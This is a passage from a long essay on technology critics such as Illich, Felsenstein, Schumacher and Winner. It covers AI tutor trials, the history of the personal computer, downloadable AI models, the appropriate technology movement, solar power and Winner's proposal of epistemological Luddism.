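Cars had transformed most rich cities before anyone made these calculations, but AI tutors are still new enough that researchers can compare classes with and without them. Two randomised trials reported in 2026 found gains of very different sizes.

The larger gain came from Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classes. Researchers asked mathematics teachers to use Guided Learning, a feature that coaches students through problems, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Classes with the tool scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The average student used the tool for 15 hours, according to Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI*. Google makes the tool and helped to run the trial.

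Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Students in the treated grades practised mathematics on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. They gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly what earlier research would predict for the website without AI. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, mostly with one- or two-word answers or by clicking a suggested prompt. The trial therefore provides good evidence about whether students will use a tutor but little about the effects of heavy use.

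If Illich is right, using a tutor more should eventually stop helping students and start harming them. In Tennessee, gains were largest in the year when students practised most, so those students had evidently not reached that point. Comparing the two trials can't show whether the amount of use explains their different results, because the trials also differed in country, teaching and type of test.

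There is better evidence on how people use a tool. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Oreopoulos and Low describe, high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. Restrictions do not always help, however. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students a textbook alone, a tutor they could use only after reading by themselves, or a tutor they could use throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with unrestricted access beat those who had to wait by 0.21. Withholding answers forces students to do the work themselves, whereas delaying help does not.

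So far, how students use a tutor looks like a better guide to whether it helps or harms them than how much they use it. That fits Illich's ideal of convivial tools, which leave the user in charge, better than it fits his emphasis on scale. But none of these experiments tests a threshold directly. To do that, researchers would have to assign similar students to, say, one, three or six hours a week with the same tutor, then examine them all without it.

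### Finding out in time

One objection to Illich's remedy is that people recognise a threshold only after they have crossed it. He came close to admitting this: "Radical monopoly is generally discovered only when it is too late." His forecasts were poor. He wrote in 1973 that feeding the hungry was guaranteed to increase starvation by 1985, but the share of the world's people who go hungry fell.

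The experiment with GPT-4 suggests that some harm can be detected early. A school that looked only at practice problems would have seen an improvement, but the harm appeared as soon as students sat an exam without the tool. Illich saw a similar gap in medicine, where he thought doctors kept reporting progress against their own goals while patients stopped getting healthier. A useful early test is therefore to measure how well the original purpose is being met, separately from the system's own output and, where possible, without the tool. This won't predict the exact threshold, but it can detect harm while people still have time to change course.

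The test requires people who still manage without the tool, and a radical monopoly leaves hardly any. Researchers can't find a Los Angeles without cars the way they can find a class without an AI tutor. Limits are easiest to set before a society depends on the tool, but at that point few people see any reason to want them. Illich noticed this problem with his own proposal. He wrote that a speed limit seemed implausible as an election issue to the rich, who were used to speed, and irrelevant to the poor, who had never had it.

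## Did the personal computer become a convivial tool?

Besides proposing limits on speed and size, Illich described the tools that people should have instead, which he called convivial. Anybody can easily use such a tool, he wrote, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. One person's use does not interfere with another's, nobody needs a certificate, and the tool's existence obliges nobody to use it. Illich knew that "convivial" suggested tipsy good cheer in English, but he meant something closer to self-restraint among friends.

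Illich's main modern example was the telephone. Anyone with a coin could call whomever they liked, to do business, declare love or pick a quarrel, and no official could decide what they said. The telephone system was also a product of advanced engineering under central administration, so he plainly accepted complex machines. The philosopher Carl Mitcham, in a 1991 commentary on Illich's book, contrasts the telephone with radio and television, which leave most people consuming what professionals have programmed.

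A motorway meets almost none of the criteria for a convivial tool. Only people with a suitable vehicle can use it, they can join and leave only where engineers have built a junction, and it blocks the way for anyone on foot. Illich thought public ownership would not help, because networks of such roads did harm no matter who owned them, even a workers' commune.

The telephone is a weaker example of a convivial tool than Illich suggested. Once employers and doctors assume that everyone has a phone, a person without one is in trouble, even though callers can say whatever they like. Illich did not ask whether the telephone had already become compulsory in this way. But he did say that his criteria were guidelines for a society's whole mix of tools, and that a convivial society could keep some tools that did not meet them.

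### A terminal in a record shop

At least one engineer, Lee Felsenstein, used these ideas as a design brief. He studied electrical engineering at Berkeley and helped run the printing machines for the Free Speech Movement, the student protest of 1964. He saw strangers start talking to each other and wanted a technology that would keep them talking. Volunteers in the area already ran "switchboards", telephone referral services that relied on boxes of index cards, but the volunteers tended to burn out and leave their files in a mess.

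In San Francisco, the nonprofit Resource One had obtained a mainframe computer for community use. Its programmers wrote software to store and search the switchboards' files. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2012), Felsenstein recalls that they then invited the switchboards to rent a terminal for $150 a month, and that the switchboards replied, "Who are you?" His colleague Efrem Lipkin suggested putting a terminal in a public place to see who used it.

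Community Memory opened on 8 August 1973 at a student-owned record shop in Berkeley. Felsenstein's *Community Memory* describes a noisy teletype inside a padded cardboard box, with two holes for the user's hands. The instructions were to think of a word, type it and press the green button. Lipkin expected people to look for jobs, cars and housing. They did, but musicians also moved their notices over from the bulletin board behind the terminal, and a street poet advertised his work with samples.

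When the organisers asked where to find good bagels, one reply gave the phone number of a former bagel maker who would teach people to make them. Felsenstein recognised an idea from *Deschooling Society*, in which Illich had suggested using computers to match people who wanted to learn something with people who could teach it. Nobody checked whether anyone took up the offer.

The terminal met Illich's criteria well. It was free, needed no training and let users choose the subject. It was also hard to search, because people could invent their own index words and used most of them only once. In early 1974 the group moved it a few blocks to a shop named after the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and most of the musicians did not follow. According to Felsenstein and Aboba, the network never had more than about four terminals. The group shut down this first version in January 1975 and later built others.

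### What Felsenstein took from Illich

Felsenstein had thought of a community computer network by about 1970, before he drew on Illich. *Tools for Conviviality* gave him a solution to a maintenance problem. The newer display terminals cost $1,500 each, and he did not trust the people he paid to look after them. One technician dropped a keyboard, knocked the lid off a chip, said it would be fine and put it back. Other people advised Felsenstein to armour the terminals against the public. Illich's book suggested to him that the public could instead protect, repair and improve the terminals if he designed them for that.

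He set out the design in 1974 in a document subtitled "A Convivial Cybernetic Device". It has three features that follow from the idea:

- **Repair.** Separate modules plug into a shared set of wires, called a bus, so a user can replace one without rebuilding the rest.
- **Modification.** The machine starts as a plain terminal built around its memory. Its owners can add a processor when prices fall, and turn it into a full computer.
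- **Learning by use.** Felsenstein wrote that equipment in a public place "must grow a computer club around itself", so that the people who used it would also come to understand it.

*The Tom Swift Terminal* (Felsenstein, 1974) also argued that the more complex a device is, the less useful it is to society. Felsenstein was partly adding to Illich, who had not made repair one of his criteria. Illich complained that simple pliers and screwdrivers could no longer mend a modern car, but he saw this as an abuse that changed the tool no more than a murder changes a knife. Felsenstein had the better argument, because when only a contractor can fix a machine, its users depend on the contractor.

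Nobody had built the terminal by 1975. That January a magazine advertised the Altair, a cheap computer kit, and a company started by Felsenstein's friends asked him to adapt his design for the Altair. He produced a display board that let the screen and the processor share memory. He says that about 10,000 were sold and that other manufacturers then adopted the arrangement as standard.

### The hobbyists

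The Homebrew Computer Club formed around the Altair. Thirty people came to its first meeting, in a Menlo Park garage in March 1975, and Felsenstein soon took over as chairman. He writes in *Homebrew Computer Club* that he gave each speaker about 90 seconds to say what interested them, then let everyone find the people they wanted to talk to. By 1978 the mailing list had about 3,500 names. He counts 23 companies that began at the club, including Apple.

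Felsenstein thinks it helped that the early machines were so bad. The Altair was unreliable and did very little, so its owners had to learn far more electronics than they had expected. The hobbyists' machines gave their owners great freedom to modify them, but most people could not easily use a computer that they had to solder together and program with switches. He later designed the Osborne 1, a portable computer of 1981 that came in a closed case with its software included and was much easier to start using.

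For a few years the hobbyists influenced the industry. Seaman (2001), in *Free Hardware Design*, quotes Felsenstein's claim that IBM's first attempt at a small computer failed because it was closed, and that its 1981 PC followed the hobbyists' rules. IBM published enough of the PC's design for outsiders to write programs and build add-ons for it. IBM had its own reasons, since standard parts got the PC to market quickly, but the design let thousands of small firms extend the machine without asking permission.

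### Free software and the right to repair

Seaman traces free hardware, meaning designs that anyone may study, reuse and improve, back through the Homebrew club to Illich. He adds that it began together with free software, meaning programs that anyone may run, study, change and share. Free software closely resembles what Illich wanted, and the freedom to run a program for any purpose is nearly one of his criteria. It is harder to show that free software descends from his ideas. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, launched the free software movement in 1983, largely to preserve the habits of sharing in his laboratory. There was some contact, since Richard Greenblatt, a well-known programmer from that laboratory, had helped start Resource One's search software on a visit. But similar ideas probably developed independently in both places.

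Free software has been widely adopted and has lasted for more than forty years. Linux, the best-known example, runs on Android phones, most of the internet's servers and the world's fastest supercomputers. Programmers can still copy and change it without anyone's consent. The Linux licence requires a company that sells an altered version to share its changes, but leaves a large gap by exempting companies that only run altered versions on their own servers.

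Campaigners for the right to repair have won laws against the practice Illich complained about. In 2012 Massachusetts voters approved a law giving independent garages access to carmakers' repair information. California now requires manufacturers of most electronics costing $100 or more to supply parts, tools and manuals for seven years after they stop making a model. In 2024 Oregon restricted parts pairing, in which software rejects a replacement part that the manufacturer has not approved. That year the European Union also passed a directive requiring manufacturers to repair products such as phones and washing machines after the guarantee runs out. Member states had until July 2026 to apply it.

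Most of the pressure for these laws came from garages, farmers and consumer groups, who had their own practical reasons. The laws give people more power over things they already own, but manufacturers still decide what to make. The laws also do little for someone whose software runs on another company's computer.

### When computing moved onto the network

Illich had turned against computers before most people owned one. In a 1982 talk in Tokyo, published as "Silence Is a Commons", he compared their effect on communication to that of fences on common pasture. He said that people on his grandfather's island had spoken with roughly equal power until the first loudspeaker arrived in 1926, after which it mattered who had the microphone. He went further in late conversations that the broadcaster David Cayley published as *The Rivers North of the Future* (2005), arguing that a person can put down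 a hammer, but a computer system makes its users part of it. If he was right, his criteria no longer apply, because they assume a user who stands apart from the tool.

By Illich's criteria, the personal computer's record as a convivial tool is mixed. The computer scientists Quinton and Stefani argue in *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth* that digital technology has gained a radical monopoly over the handling of information, and that other essential services now depend on it. This seems too strong for a laptop, which its owner can switch off and fill with free software, but it fits better now that so much computing takes place on company servers.

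Far more people can use a personal computer now than in 1975, and a small child can work a phone. But many services require an account, which the provider can close.

It has become much harder for people to use computers as seldom as they like. In Britain, for instance, people normally have to apply online for Universal Credit, the main benefit for those of working age. Someone who prefers paper is in much the same position as the barefoot Latin Americans Illich described, after schools and offices began to require shoes.

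Users can choose among many purposes because they have a vast range of programs, but they have less control over each program. Apple decides which apps most iPhone owners can install, although EU law has made it allow rival app stores since 2024. When a program runs on the provider's servers, users can't modify it or keep an old version they liked.

One person's use of a personal computer often puts others under an obligation. If a school's parents organise everything on one messaging service, the last parent has to join it, because most such services do not connect with each other. Telephone companies do connect, so people can call friends who use a different company.

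The personal computer was therefore most convivial when few people could use it. As it became easier to use, it became harder to avoid and to change. Felsenstein blames centralisation and money more than size. He told Sirius, in *Lee Felsenstein, who Started The Digital Revolution (I’m Exaggerating a Little)* (2024), that a big system can be harmless if it consists of many small groups. He was planning a fourth version of Community Memory, in which users would pay people to help them find information and judge its quality.

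### AI models that people can download

Most people use AI through a company's servers too, but some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The French company Mistral released its Large 4 model this way in October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo in December. Someone with a copy can run it privately, keep the same version for years and train it further on their own examples, and the company can't switch it off remotely. This gives users clearly more choice over what they use the model for than a hosted service does.

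It is less clear that everyone can use them. Large 4 has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Even at one byte each, these would fill a terabyte of memory, dozens of times what an ordinary laptop has. Most people who want a model that large will have to rent a computer to run it. They will then depend on a company again, though they can choose which one. Smaller models can run on a laptop.

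Freedom to modify a model includes freedom to remove its safeguards, which can put other people at risk. Kell, in *Convivial Design Heuristics for Software Systems*, describes conviviality as a balance between each person's freedom to act and everyone's freedom from domination. A fraudster with a private copy gains freedom to act in ways that harm others. Downloading a model also doesn't protect anyone from pressure to use AI. An employee whose boss expects AI-assisted output has to meet that expectation wherever the model runs.

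When Sirius asked whether AI could be made convivial, Felsenstein mostly denied that it was intelligent instead of answering the question. An older distinction from his oral history is more useful. He contrasts robotic systems, which take an order and carry it out, with systems that keep the user constantly involved, as steering does for a driver. By that standard, a model that helps someone revise a letter line by line is more convivial than one that writes and sends it, even if the two have identical weights.

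Downloadable models do worst on the qualities Felsenstein added. Anyone can inspect their weights, but nobody can read them as an engineer reads a circuit diagram, so users can't readily see how the models work. People can change a model's behaviour by training it further, often without learning why the change worked. They can't afford to train a comparable model from scratch, so they depend on a few companies for the next one.

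The Homebrew members depended on companies too. They couldn't manufacture a processor, and the Intel chip in the Altair listed for about $350. But Intel documented what every instruction did, so an amateur could design a new board around the chip and work out why the board failed. Mistral and Amazon couldn't write comparable manuals for their models.

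## Why did appropriate technology rise and then collapse?

Schumacher looked for tools that would help villagers in poor countries, who owned almost no equipment, earn a living. His remedy, intermediate technology, attracted more money and official support than any other these critics proposed, but in the United States most of that support disappeared within a few years of 1980.

Schumacher developed the idea while living what he called a double life. In *Between the 'Hand-Loom' and the 'Samson Stripper'*, Leonard (2022) reconstructs that life from Schumacher's papers. At the National Coal Board, Schumacher helped to close pits and bring in coal-cutting machines. The machines spared miners some of the hardest labour but tied them to the machines' timetable. In 1955 he spent three months in Burma assessing a development plan written by American consultants, and was privately horrified by what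 it would do to the country. By the early 1960s he was telling audiences in India that modern factories in a few cities were ruining producers everywhere else.

### What a job costs

In *Intermediate Technology*, Schumacher (1973) classified technologies by equipment cost per job. He symbolically called a village craft in a poor country a $1 technology and a modern factory a $1,000 technology. Factory goods destroyed village jobs much faster than the factories created new ones, and the unemployed moved to cities that had no work for them either. He proposed a $100 technology, which would be far more productive than the village craft but cheap enough to provide in large numbers.

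The economist Nicholas Kaldor, a wartime colleague, objected that this would waste scarce capital. He suggested that ten times as much capital per worker might produce twenty times as much output per worker. The table applies Kaldor's ratio to a district with $1 million to spend on equipment, counting the output of one workshop employee as 1.

| | Modern factories | Small workshops |
|---|---|---|
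| Equipment per job | $1,000 | $100 |
| Jobs created | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Output per worker at full capacity | 20 | 1 |
| Total output at full capacity | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Total output if the factories run at 40% of capacity | 8,000 | 10,000 |

If Kaldor was right, the district has to choose between ten times the jobs and twice the output. He preferred the output because it would make the economy grow faster, which could mean more jobs later.

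Schumacher replied that no such law existed. The factories produce more in total only if each factory worker produces more than ten times as much as a workshop worker. If each produces only five times as much, the workshops provide more output as well as more jobs. He added that modern plants in rural areas often stood idle because they lacked materials, transport or customers. Even on Kaldor's ratio, the factories produce less than the workshops when they run below half capacity.

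Kaldor also argued that a poor country has limited food and clothing with which to pay workers. Schumacher answered that unemployed people already eat, so even badly equipped workers add something to the supply.

Schumacher also argued that a technology can spread without aid only if workers can afford the equipment. In rich countries the equipment for a job cost roughly a year's income, so a worker who saved a month's pay every year could buy it in 12 years. If it cost ten years' income, the same worker would need 120 years. Villagers who see such a machine can't copy it, and Schumacher thought many of them gave up.

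The argument is sound but incomplete, because a poor country can waste other resources besides capital. Small Indian sugar factories that boil cane juice in open pans recovered only 6 to 7% of the cane's weight as sugar, according to a paper published by UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development. The paper described large vacuum-pan mills as cheaper and more efficient, and recommended the small plants only where people lacked the money or skills for anything better.

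China's later experience supports Schumacher on jobs. Employment in its rural township and village enterprises, many of them small and simply equipped, rose from about 28 million in 1978 to about 135 million in 1996. But many sold to cities and foreign buyers, whereas Schumacher had wanted villages to produce mainly for local use.

Some of the people Schumacher hoped to help did not want his tools. When he presented the idea at a Cambridge conference in 1964, many of the Indian and African delegates dismissed it and asked for the most advanced equipment available. He thought such objections came from people who were not in need themselves. That was partly true, but it was also a convenient reply for an adviser from a rich country.

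### Tools for villages

In the mid-1960s Schumacher, his Coal Board assistant George McRobie and Julia Porter of the African Development Trust founded the Intermediate Technology Development Group in London with about twenty volunteers. Schumacher wanted to leave the Coal Board to work for the group full time, but Porter told him it couldn't support him, and he stayed in his job until 1970.

The group began by publicising tools that already existed. Its 1967 catalogue, *Tools for Progress*, listed British suppliers of hand-operated rice hullers, mat looms, peanut shellers and animal-drawn ploughs. Despite the catalogue's reputation for purity, according to Leonard, it also carried a full-page Shell advertisement for pesticides and offered greenhouse smoke bombs containing DDT and similar chemicals.

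The group also designed machines. Schumacher's favourite was a small plant for making egg cartons, which Greene (1978) describes in *An Introduction to AT*. Existing machines made many times more cartons than most rural areas could use, so a district had to buy far more capacity than it needed or go without.

Governments then took up appropriate technology. In the mid-1970s the US Congress allowed the foreign aid agency to spend up to $20 million over three years on intermediate technology, which led to a new organisation, Appropriate Technology International. Germany and the Netherlands had similar bodies, GATE and TOOL.

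### A movement for people who already had machines

"Appropriate" soon replaced "intermediate" as the usual word. Winner pointed out that it means nothing until someone says what the technology should be appropriate to. In a poor country, the answer could come from local skills, materials and needs. In a rich one, the activists thought the prevailing culture was the problem, so they had to find a different standard and persuade everyone else to accept it.

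Winner traced the American movement to the exhaustion of 1960s politics. After years of protests, arrests and lost elections, many activists turned to roof gardens, solar collectors and windmills. The *Whole Earth Catalog*, which Stewart Brand first published in 1968, showed them where to buy a good cider press but left out essays on political controversies. Its last regular edition came out in 1971.

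The New Alchemy Institute tried to build a whole way of life. Its founders were young biologists who were tired of conferences where experts predicted ecological disaster but did nothing to prevent it. On Cape Cod they raised fish and tested greenhouses and windmills, and their journal printed data tables beside poems. They used Canadian government money to build an "ark" on Prince Edward Island, which was meant to provide a family's food, energy and shelter for no more than the price of a new house.

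The Centre for Alternative Technology opened in Wales in 1974 on similar principles. Harper (2016), in *Alternative Technology and Social Organisation in an Institutional Setting*, recalls that its members took decisions by consensus, rotated the chores and paid each other according to need. Harper, who worked there for thirty years, watched them give up many of these practices and come to accept mainstream technology. He describes wider take-up of the movement's technologies as extremely limited.

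The 1973 oil crisis gave appropriate technology new urgency, and officials began to take an interest. Governor Jerry Brown created California's Office of Appropriate Technology in 1976, and federal anti-poverty money paid for a National Center for Appropriate Technology in Butte, Montana. The Department of Energy offered inventors and community groups grants of up to $50,000.

Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1977) reported that *Small Is Beautiful* had sold more than 300,000 copies by March 1977. That year Schumacher toured the United States for six weeks, spoke to packed halls and met President Carter. He died of a heart attack on a Swiss train a few months later.

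Greene wrote about the movement near its peak. A federally funded directory had about 200 American entries, and some 200 people, mostly government employees, belonged to a network called Friends of Appropriate Technology. The electric utilities took the movement seriously enough to fill an issue of their association's magazine with attacks on it. Yet nine out of ten people Greene informally asked had never heard of it.

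### The better mousetrap

The activists had to explain how a few hundred groups would change an industrial economy. Winner thought most of them relied on the old American saying that the world will beat a path to the door of anyone who makes a better mousetrap. Someone would build a solar house, the neighbours would see that it worked and copy it, and eventually the country would not need nuclear power stations. This is why the movement put so much effort into manuals, catalogues and demonstration sites.

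One of Winner's three criticisms was that the activists had no plan for dealing with the companies and agencies that controlled energy and farming. Greene had heard the same worry from some members of the movement, who asked whether small technologies could spread while powerful institutions depended on large ones.

They also neglected history. If industrial societies had taken a wrong turn, someone should have been able to show where, what the alternatives were and why they lost. Without that history, reformers can't tell whether a technology failed because it was worse or because its opponents had more power. Winner thought this ignorance made many of their projects irrelevant to the practices they hoped to replace.

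Many of the devices also didn't work. Visitors to demonstration sites regularly heard that the windmill was under repair and that the solar collector should be working by next week. Few groups had the time or money to test and correct a design before announcing it. These failures were especially damaging because the movement relied on people copying its designs, and neighbours who saw a broken windmill were discouraged from building one.

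The movement's goals also conflicted. Robin Clarke, a British activist, listed 35 features of "soft" technology, including low pollution, democratic politics and craft production, and presented them as a coherent system. Winner replied that wood stoves had badly polluted the air in some towns, and that some of the worst sweatshops in history used much labour and little machinery.

Willoughby (1990), in *Technology Choice*, describes research in India, led by A. K. N. Reddy, on plants that turn cattle dung into cooking gas. Where a few landowners dominated a village, small family-sized plants widened the gap between them and the poor. Larger plants that groups of peasants owned jointly would have helped the poor more. Willoughby concludes that appropriate technology should mean a method of fitting tools to their surroundings, including who holds power there, without assuming that the most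 suitable tools will be small.

### The evening of 4 November 1980

Winner dated the movement's death to the night Ronald Reagan won the presidency. A writer in *The New Atlantis*, an American journal about technology and society, called this ludicrous. It clearly is for the movement as a whole, since the New Alchemists kept going until 1991 and Schumacher's group in London is still at work. Winner himself wrote that the idea would probably survive in some form.

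The date fits the loss of official support in the United States much better. In 1981 the new administration abolished the agency that had funded the Butte center and cut the budget of the federal Solar Energy Research Institute by more than half. California's office closed in 1983, after George Deukmejian, a Republican, succeeded Brown. The Butte center survived on contracts, and since 1987 it has run an advice service for farmers, which is useful work but far less ambitious than reforming industrial society.

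Winner argued that activists had depended on sympathetic officials more than they realised. They thought of themselves as a grassroots movement, but their ideas got a hearing because moderates and liberals ran the relevant agencies.

The historian Carroll Pursell puts more weight on the opposition and on culture. In his account, small-scale energy, farming and building threatened utilities, agribusiness and large manufacturers, which had the political strength to resist. He also argues that Americans associated large, powerful and military technology with masculinity, and that the "soft" alternative came to look weak as the country celebrated toughness under Reagan. This could help explain why contempt for the movement went beyond arguments about cost. But the explanation is hard to test because a simpler cause emerged in the same years.

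Energy became cheap again. The price of oil fell from 1981 and roughly halved in 1986. The federal tax credit for household solar equipment expired at the end of 1985, and most of the companies that had sold solar water heaters closed. People who had wanted a solar collector mainly to save money no longer had much reason to buy one, whatever their views on masculinity or the power of utilities.

None of this explains the trouble in development work, where neither American elections nor the price of heating oil mattered as much.

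### A pump for $25

Paul Polak, founder of the development organisation IDE, thought the movement died around 2000 through its own failings. In *The Death of Appropriate Technology I*, Polak (2010) argues that well-meaning tinkerers ran it when it needed entrepreneurs. He once met an engineer on a plane who was designing a combined plough, cultivator and cart for poor African farmers but had no idea what it would cost. A widely publicised project to promote such tool carriers later spent millions of dollars and failed because small farmers couldn't afford them.

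As far as Polak knew, only a handful of the movement's tools had ever reached more than 10,000 people who needed them. GATE and TOOL shut down when disillusioned donors withdrew, and Congress stopped funding Appropriate Technology International. Schumacher's group survived and changed its name to Practical Action in 2005.

His counterexample is the treadle pump, which a farmer works by stepping up and down on two poles to raise water from a shallow well. IDE's version cost $25, including the well, and by his count more than 2.5 million had sold. Farmers could use it to grow vegetables in the dry season, when prices were high, and quickly earn back the cost.

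The pump supports Polak's point about price, but it is poor evidence against the tinkerers. Gunnar Barnes, an engineer with a church-backed aid programme in Bangladesh, designed it around 1980, and it was cheap, simple and easy for a local workshop to build, just as Schumacher had recommended. IDE recruited manufacturers, dealers and well-drillers who each made money from a sale, and it advertised the pump. Aid donors paid for much of that promotion, so the pump did not spread through the market alone. Many Bangladeshi farmers later switched to small diesel pumps.

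When a tool is sold rather than given away, its users also have the power to refuse to buy it. The PlayPump, a playground roundabout that draws water as children spin it, had no such check. Peterson (2008), in *Appropriate Technology*, reports that villages in five southern African countries had more than a thousand of them. Each cost several thousand dollars, more than a village could easily pay, so a charity often raised the money. Visitors later found women struggling to turn the wheels by hand when no children wanted to play, and the American charity behind the scheme closed in 2010. A village spending its own money would probably have bought several ordinary hand pumps instead.

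But Polak's test leaves out people who have no money to spend, and it doesn't measure who makes decisions. Farmers who bought the pump gained control over when they watered their fields but no influence over land ownership, which Reddy's work on dung gas suggests can matter more than the machine.

### What the mainstream kept

Adrian Smith finds that the British movement's ideas spread more widely than its machines. Its detailed picture of a decentralised, ecological society could persuade fellow activists, but it put off the companies and ministries that had money for research. When officials considered wind power, they wanted huge turbines to feed the national grid and compared the cost per unit of electricity with that of coal. The activists had instead started by asking how people might live within the energy available nearby.

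In Smith's account, outside institutions later took up the parts of appropriate technology that suited them. His clearest case is organic farming, whose pioneers wanted mixed farms that fed their own districts. Supermarkets wanted large quantities of uniform vegetables year-round, so they favoured big specialist growers, rejected misshapen produce and, when Smith wrote in the early 2000s, imported about 70% of what they sold. Farmers used fewer chemicals as a result, but the local food economy hardly developed.

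Absorption can leave users with more than that. Denmark had a tradition of rural cooperatives, small firms that made farm machinery, and schools that valued craft skills. Local groups built modest wind turbines and improved them through experience. The government opened a test station, gave the turbines access to the grid and subsidised cooperatives that bought them. By the early 2000s Danish companies had about half the world market. They had moved far from their origins, but by then many Danes had owned a share in a turbine.

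This account explains more than the others because it also covers the movement's partial success. Reagan and cheap oil can explain why the money disappeared, and Polak's argument can explain why poor farmers ignored an expensive plough, but neither explains why organic food and wind turbines became big businesses after the movement promoting them had faded. Smith's comparison with Denmark also offers a practical answer to Winner's complaint about power, since the Danish activists had cooperatives, manufacturers and a friendly government to work with.

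### Who controls solar power?

Solar electricity is the best test of these explanations, because Winner wrote about it in 1986 while the outcome was still open. He saw three possible arrangements: large solar farms feeding the existing grid, panels on individual roofs, or medium-sized systems run by neighbourhoods. He wanted people to consider which would spread responsibility most widely, not just which produced the cheapest electricity. He predicted that they wouldn't get the chance, because oil companies were buying up the small solar firms and he expected solar power to become as centralised as everything else.

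Others in the movement were more hopeful. Amory Lovins, its leading writer on energy, suggested that if communities could produce their own energy, political and economic power would disperse too. Peterson notes that many advocates wanted households and towns to leave the grid.

For a long time it hardly mattered who was right, because solar panels cost too much. In the mid-1970s they cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in today's money. Even cautious forecasts of solar use were too high. Greene cites a forecast in an official 1972 American study that solar energy might meet about 10% of the country's needs by 2020. The actual figure was little more than 1%. By 2025 panels cost around 10 cents a watt.

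Laboratories, governments and manufacturers did more to develop solar power than oil companies or hobbyists did. American laboratories and the space programme developed the early cells, and Japan subsidised household systems in the 1990s. In 2000 Germany passed a law that made grid companies buy solar power at a fixed, generous price for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers then built enormous factories to meet the demand, with help from cheap loans and local governments, and they now account for more than 80% of production at every main stage of making solar panels.

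The movement did contribute to this. German solar campaigners had worked out the fixed-price idea in the early 1990s and persuaded cities such as Aachen to try it. The Green party, which Winner had named as the strongest heir to appropriate technology, was in the governing coalition when the national law passed. These activists changed the rules so that people could afford solar panels while they were still expensive, rather than waiting for the technology to sell itself. Mass production then brought the price down.

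Winner's prediction was about half right. Solar power supplied around 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and large solar farms produced most of it. In the United States, small systems generated a little over a quarter of the solar total. But around two fifths of the solar capacity added worldwide each year now goes on roofs and other small sites, far more than he expected. About one Australian home in three has panels. Pakistan has come closest to the spontaneous spread that the activists of the 1970s imagined. Grid power there is expensive and unreliable, and families, farmers and factories imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024 with little official planning. That is over a third of the capacity of the country's conventional power stations.

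Owning a solar panel gives a household limited control over its electricity. It can cut its bills and, with a battery, keep the lights on when the grid fails. Without suitable equipment, however, most rooftop systems shut down in a power cut to avoid electrocuting repair crews.

Officials and companies still set many of the terms. In 2023 California cut by about three quarters the amount new solar customers earn for power they send to the grid. Since 2020 South Australia has required that new systems can be switched off remotely when the grid has too much power. The US tax credit for homeowners who buy their own panels ended on 31 December 2025, forty years after its predecessor. Companies that lease panels to households could still claim a credit in 2026, so federal policy that year favoured leasing over household ownership.

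Solar power departs furthest from Schumacher's ideas in its manufacturing. He wanted equipment that local workshops could make from local materials and repair themselves, whereas solar cells come from one of the most concentrated industries in the world. But panels last for 25 years or more and need no fuel. If Chinese factories stopped exporting tomorrow, a farmer in Pakistan could keep pumping water with the panels already in the field. Diesel suppliers have much more power over a neighbour who has to keep buying fuel for a pump.

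## What can be learned by switching a system off?

Most of these reformers proposed alternatives before anyone had worked out what people relied on in the existing systems. In the last chapter of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner suggested finding that out first. He had considered ending the book with design rules for better technology, but expected them to make little impression. Instead, he proposed epistemological Luddism (epistemology is the theory of knowledge), which meant disconnecting a system for a while to study what it does.

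Winner started from a claim by Glenn Seaborg, a nuclear chemist who had chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, that people built technology and could therefore tear it down or change it at will. Winner thought this was almost pure fantasy, since societies keep adding to their technology and rarely take any of it apart. But he liked the idea of taking something apart to understand it.

The name is easy to misunderstand, so he ruled out smashing machines and any act that would endanger life or safety. He had some sympathy, though, for the original Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. In his account, they reasonably asked whether a new machine improved the product and whether it improved the work.

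### Three ways to disconnect

In the simplest version, a group agrees in advance to give up a device, such as the car, the television or the telephone, for a set time. Winner expected the members to experience something like withdrawal, and he wanted them to treat every discomfort as evidence. They would examine the habits they had built around the device, how it had shaped their dealings with each other, and how the larger network behind it organised their days. A family without its car might discover that the children never walk anywhere, that they see their grandparents only when somebody drives, and that no bus reaches the hospital. At the end, the group would decide whether to take the device back, and on what terms.

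A school, factory or public agency can do something similar by disconnecting one crucial link in its operations. Winner admitted that the most likely result was chaos, but he thought many institutions already ran on hidden chaos that was better exposed. With the link gone, the staff would have to ask what the institution was for and whether the technology had been helping.

In the version he considered most important, people simply stop repairing systems as they break down. He complained that cities spent huge sums propping up failing freeways, water supplies, power networks and sewers. Letting these systems fail is hard to reconcile with his promise not to endanger anyone, because failed sewers will soon make residents sick. It is also a poor experiment, since nobody can reconnect a system that has fallen apart.

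Switching a system off has worked for a road, though. In 1986 San Francisco's voters rejected a plan to demolish the Embarcadero Freeway, an elevated road along the waterfront. An earthquake closed it three years later, and drivers found other routes. The city then chose to pull it down and build a boulevard, over the protests of Chinatown merchants who had lost customers. The closure gave the city information that the voters of 1986 had lacked, although the city wasn't following Winner.

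### A week off, or a change of view

As far as Winner knew in 1977, nobody had practised epistemological Luddism, except perhaps the social critic Paul Goodman on occasion. Winner later set it as an exercise for his own students, who went without a technology they depended on for a week, wrote down what happened and discussed it in class. Nordmann (2021), in *Epistemological Luddism*, quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner described the exercise and recommended "tiny, modest steps". He also challenged anyone with plans for rebuilding society to try living without one part of it for a week or a month first. Bennett (2021), in *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, calls epistemological Luddism a radical proposal, a description that fits the idea of letting freeways crumble much better than it fits a week without a phone.

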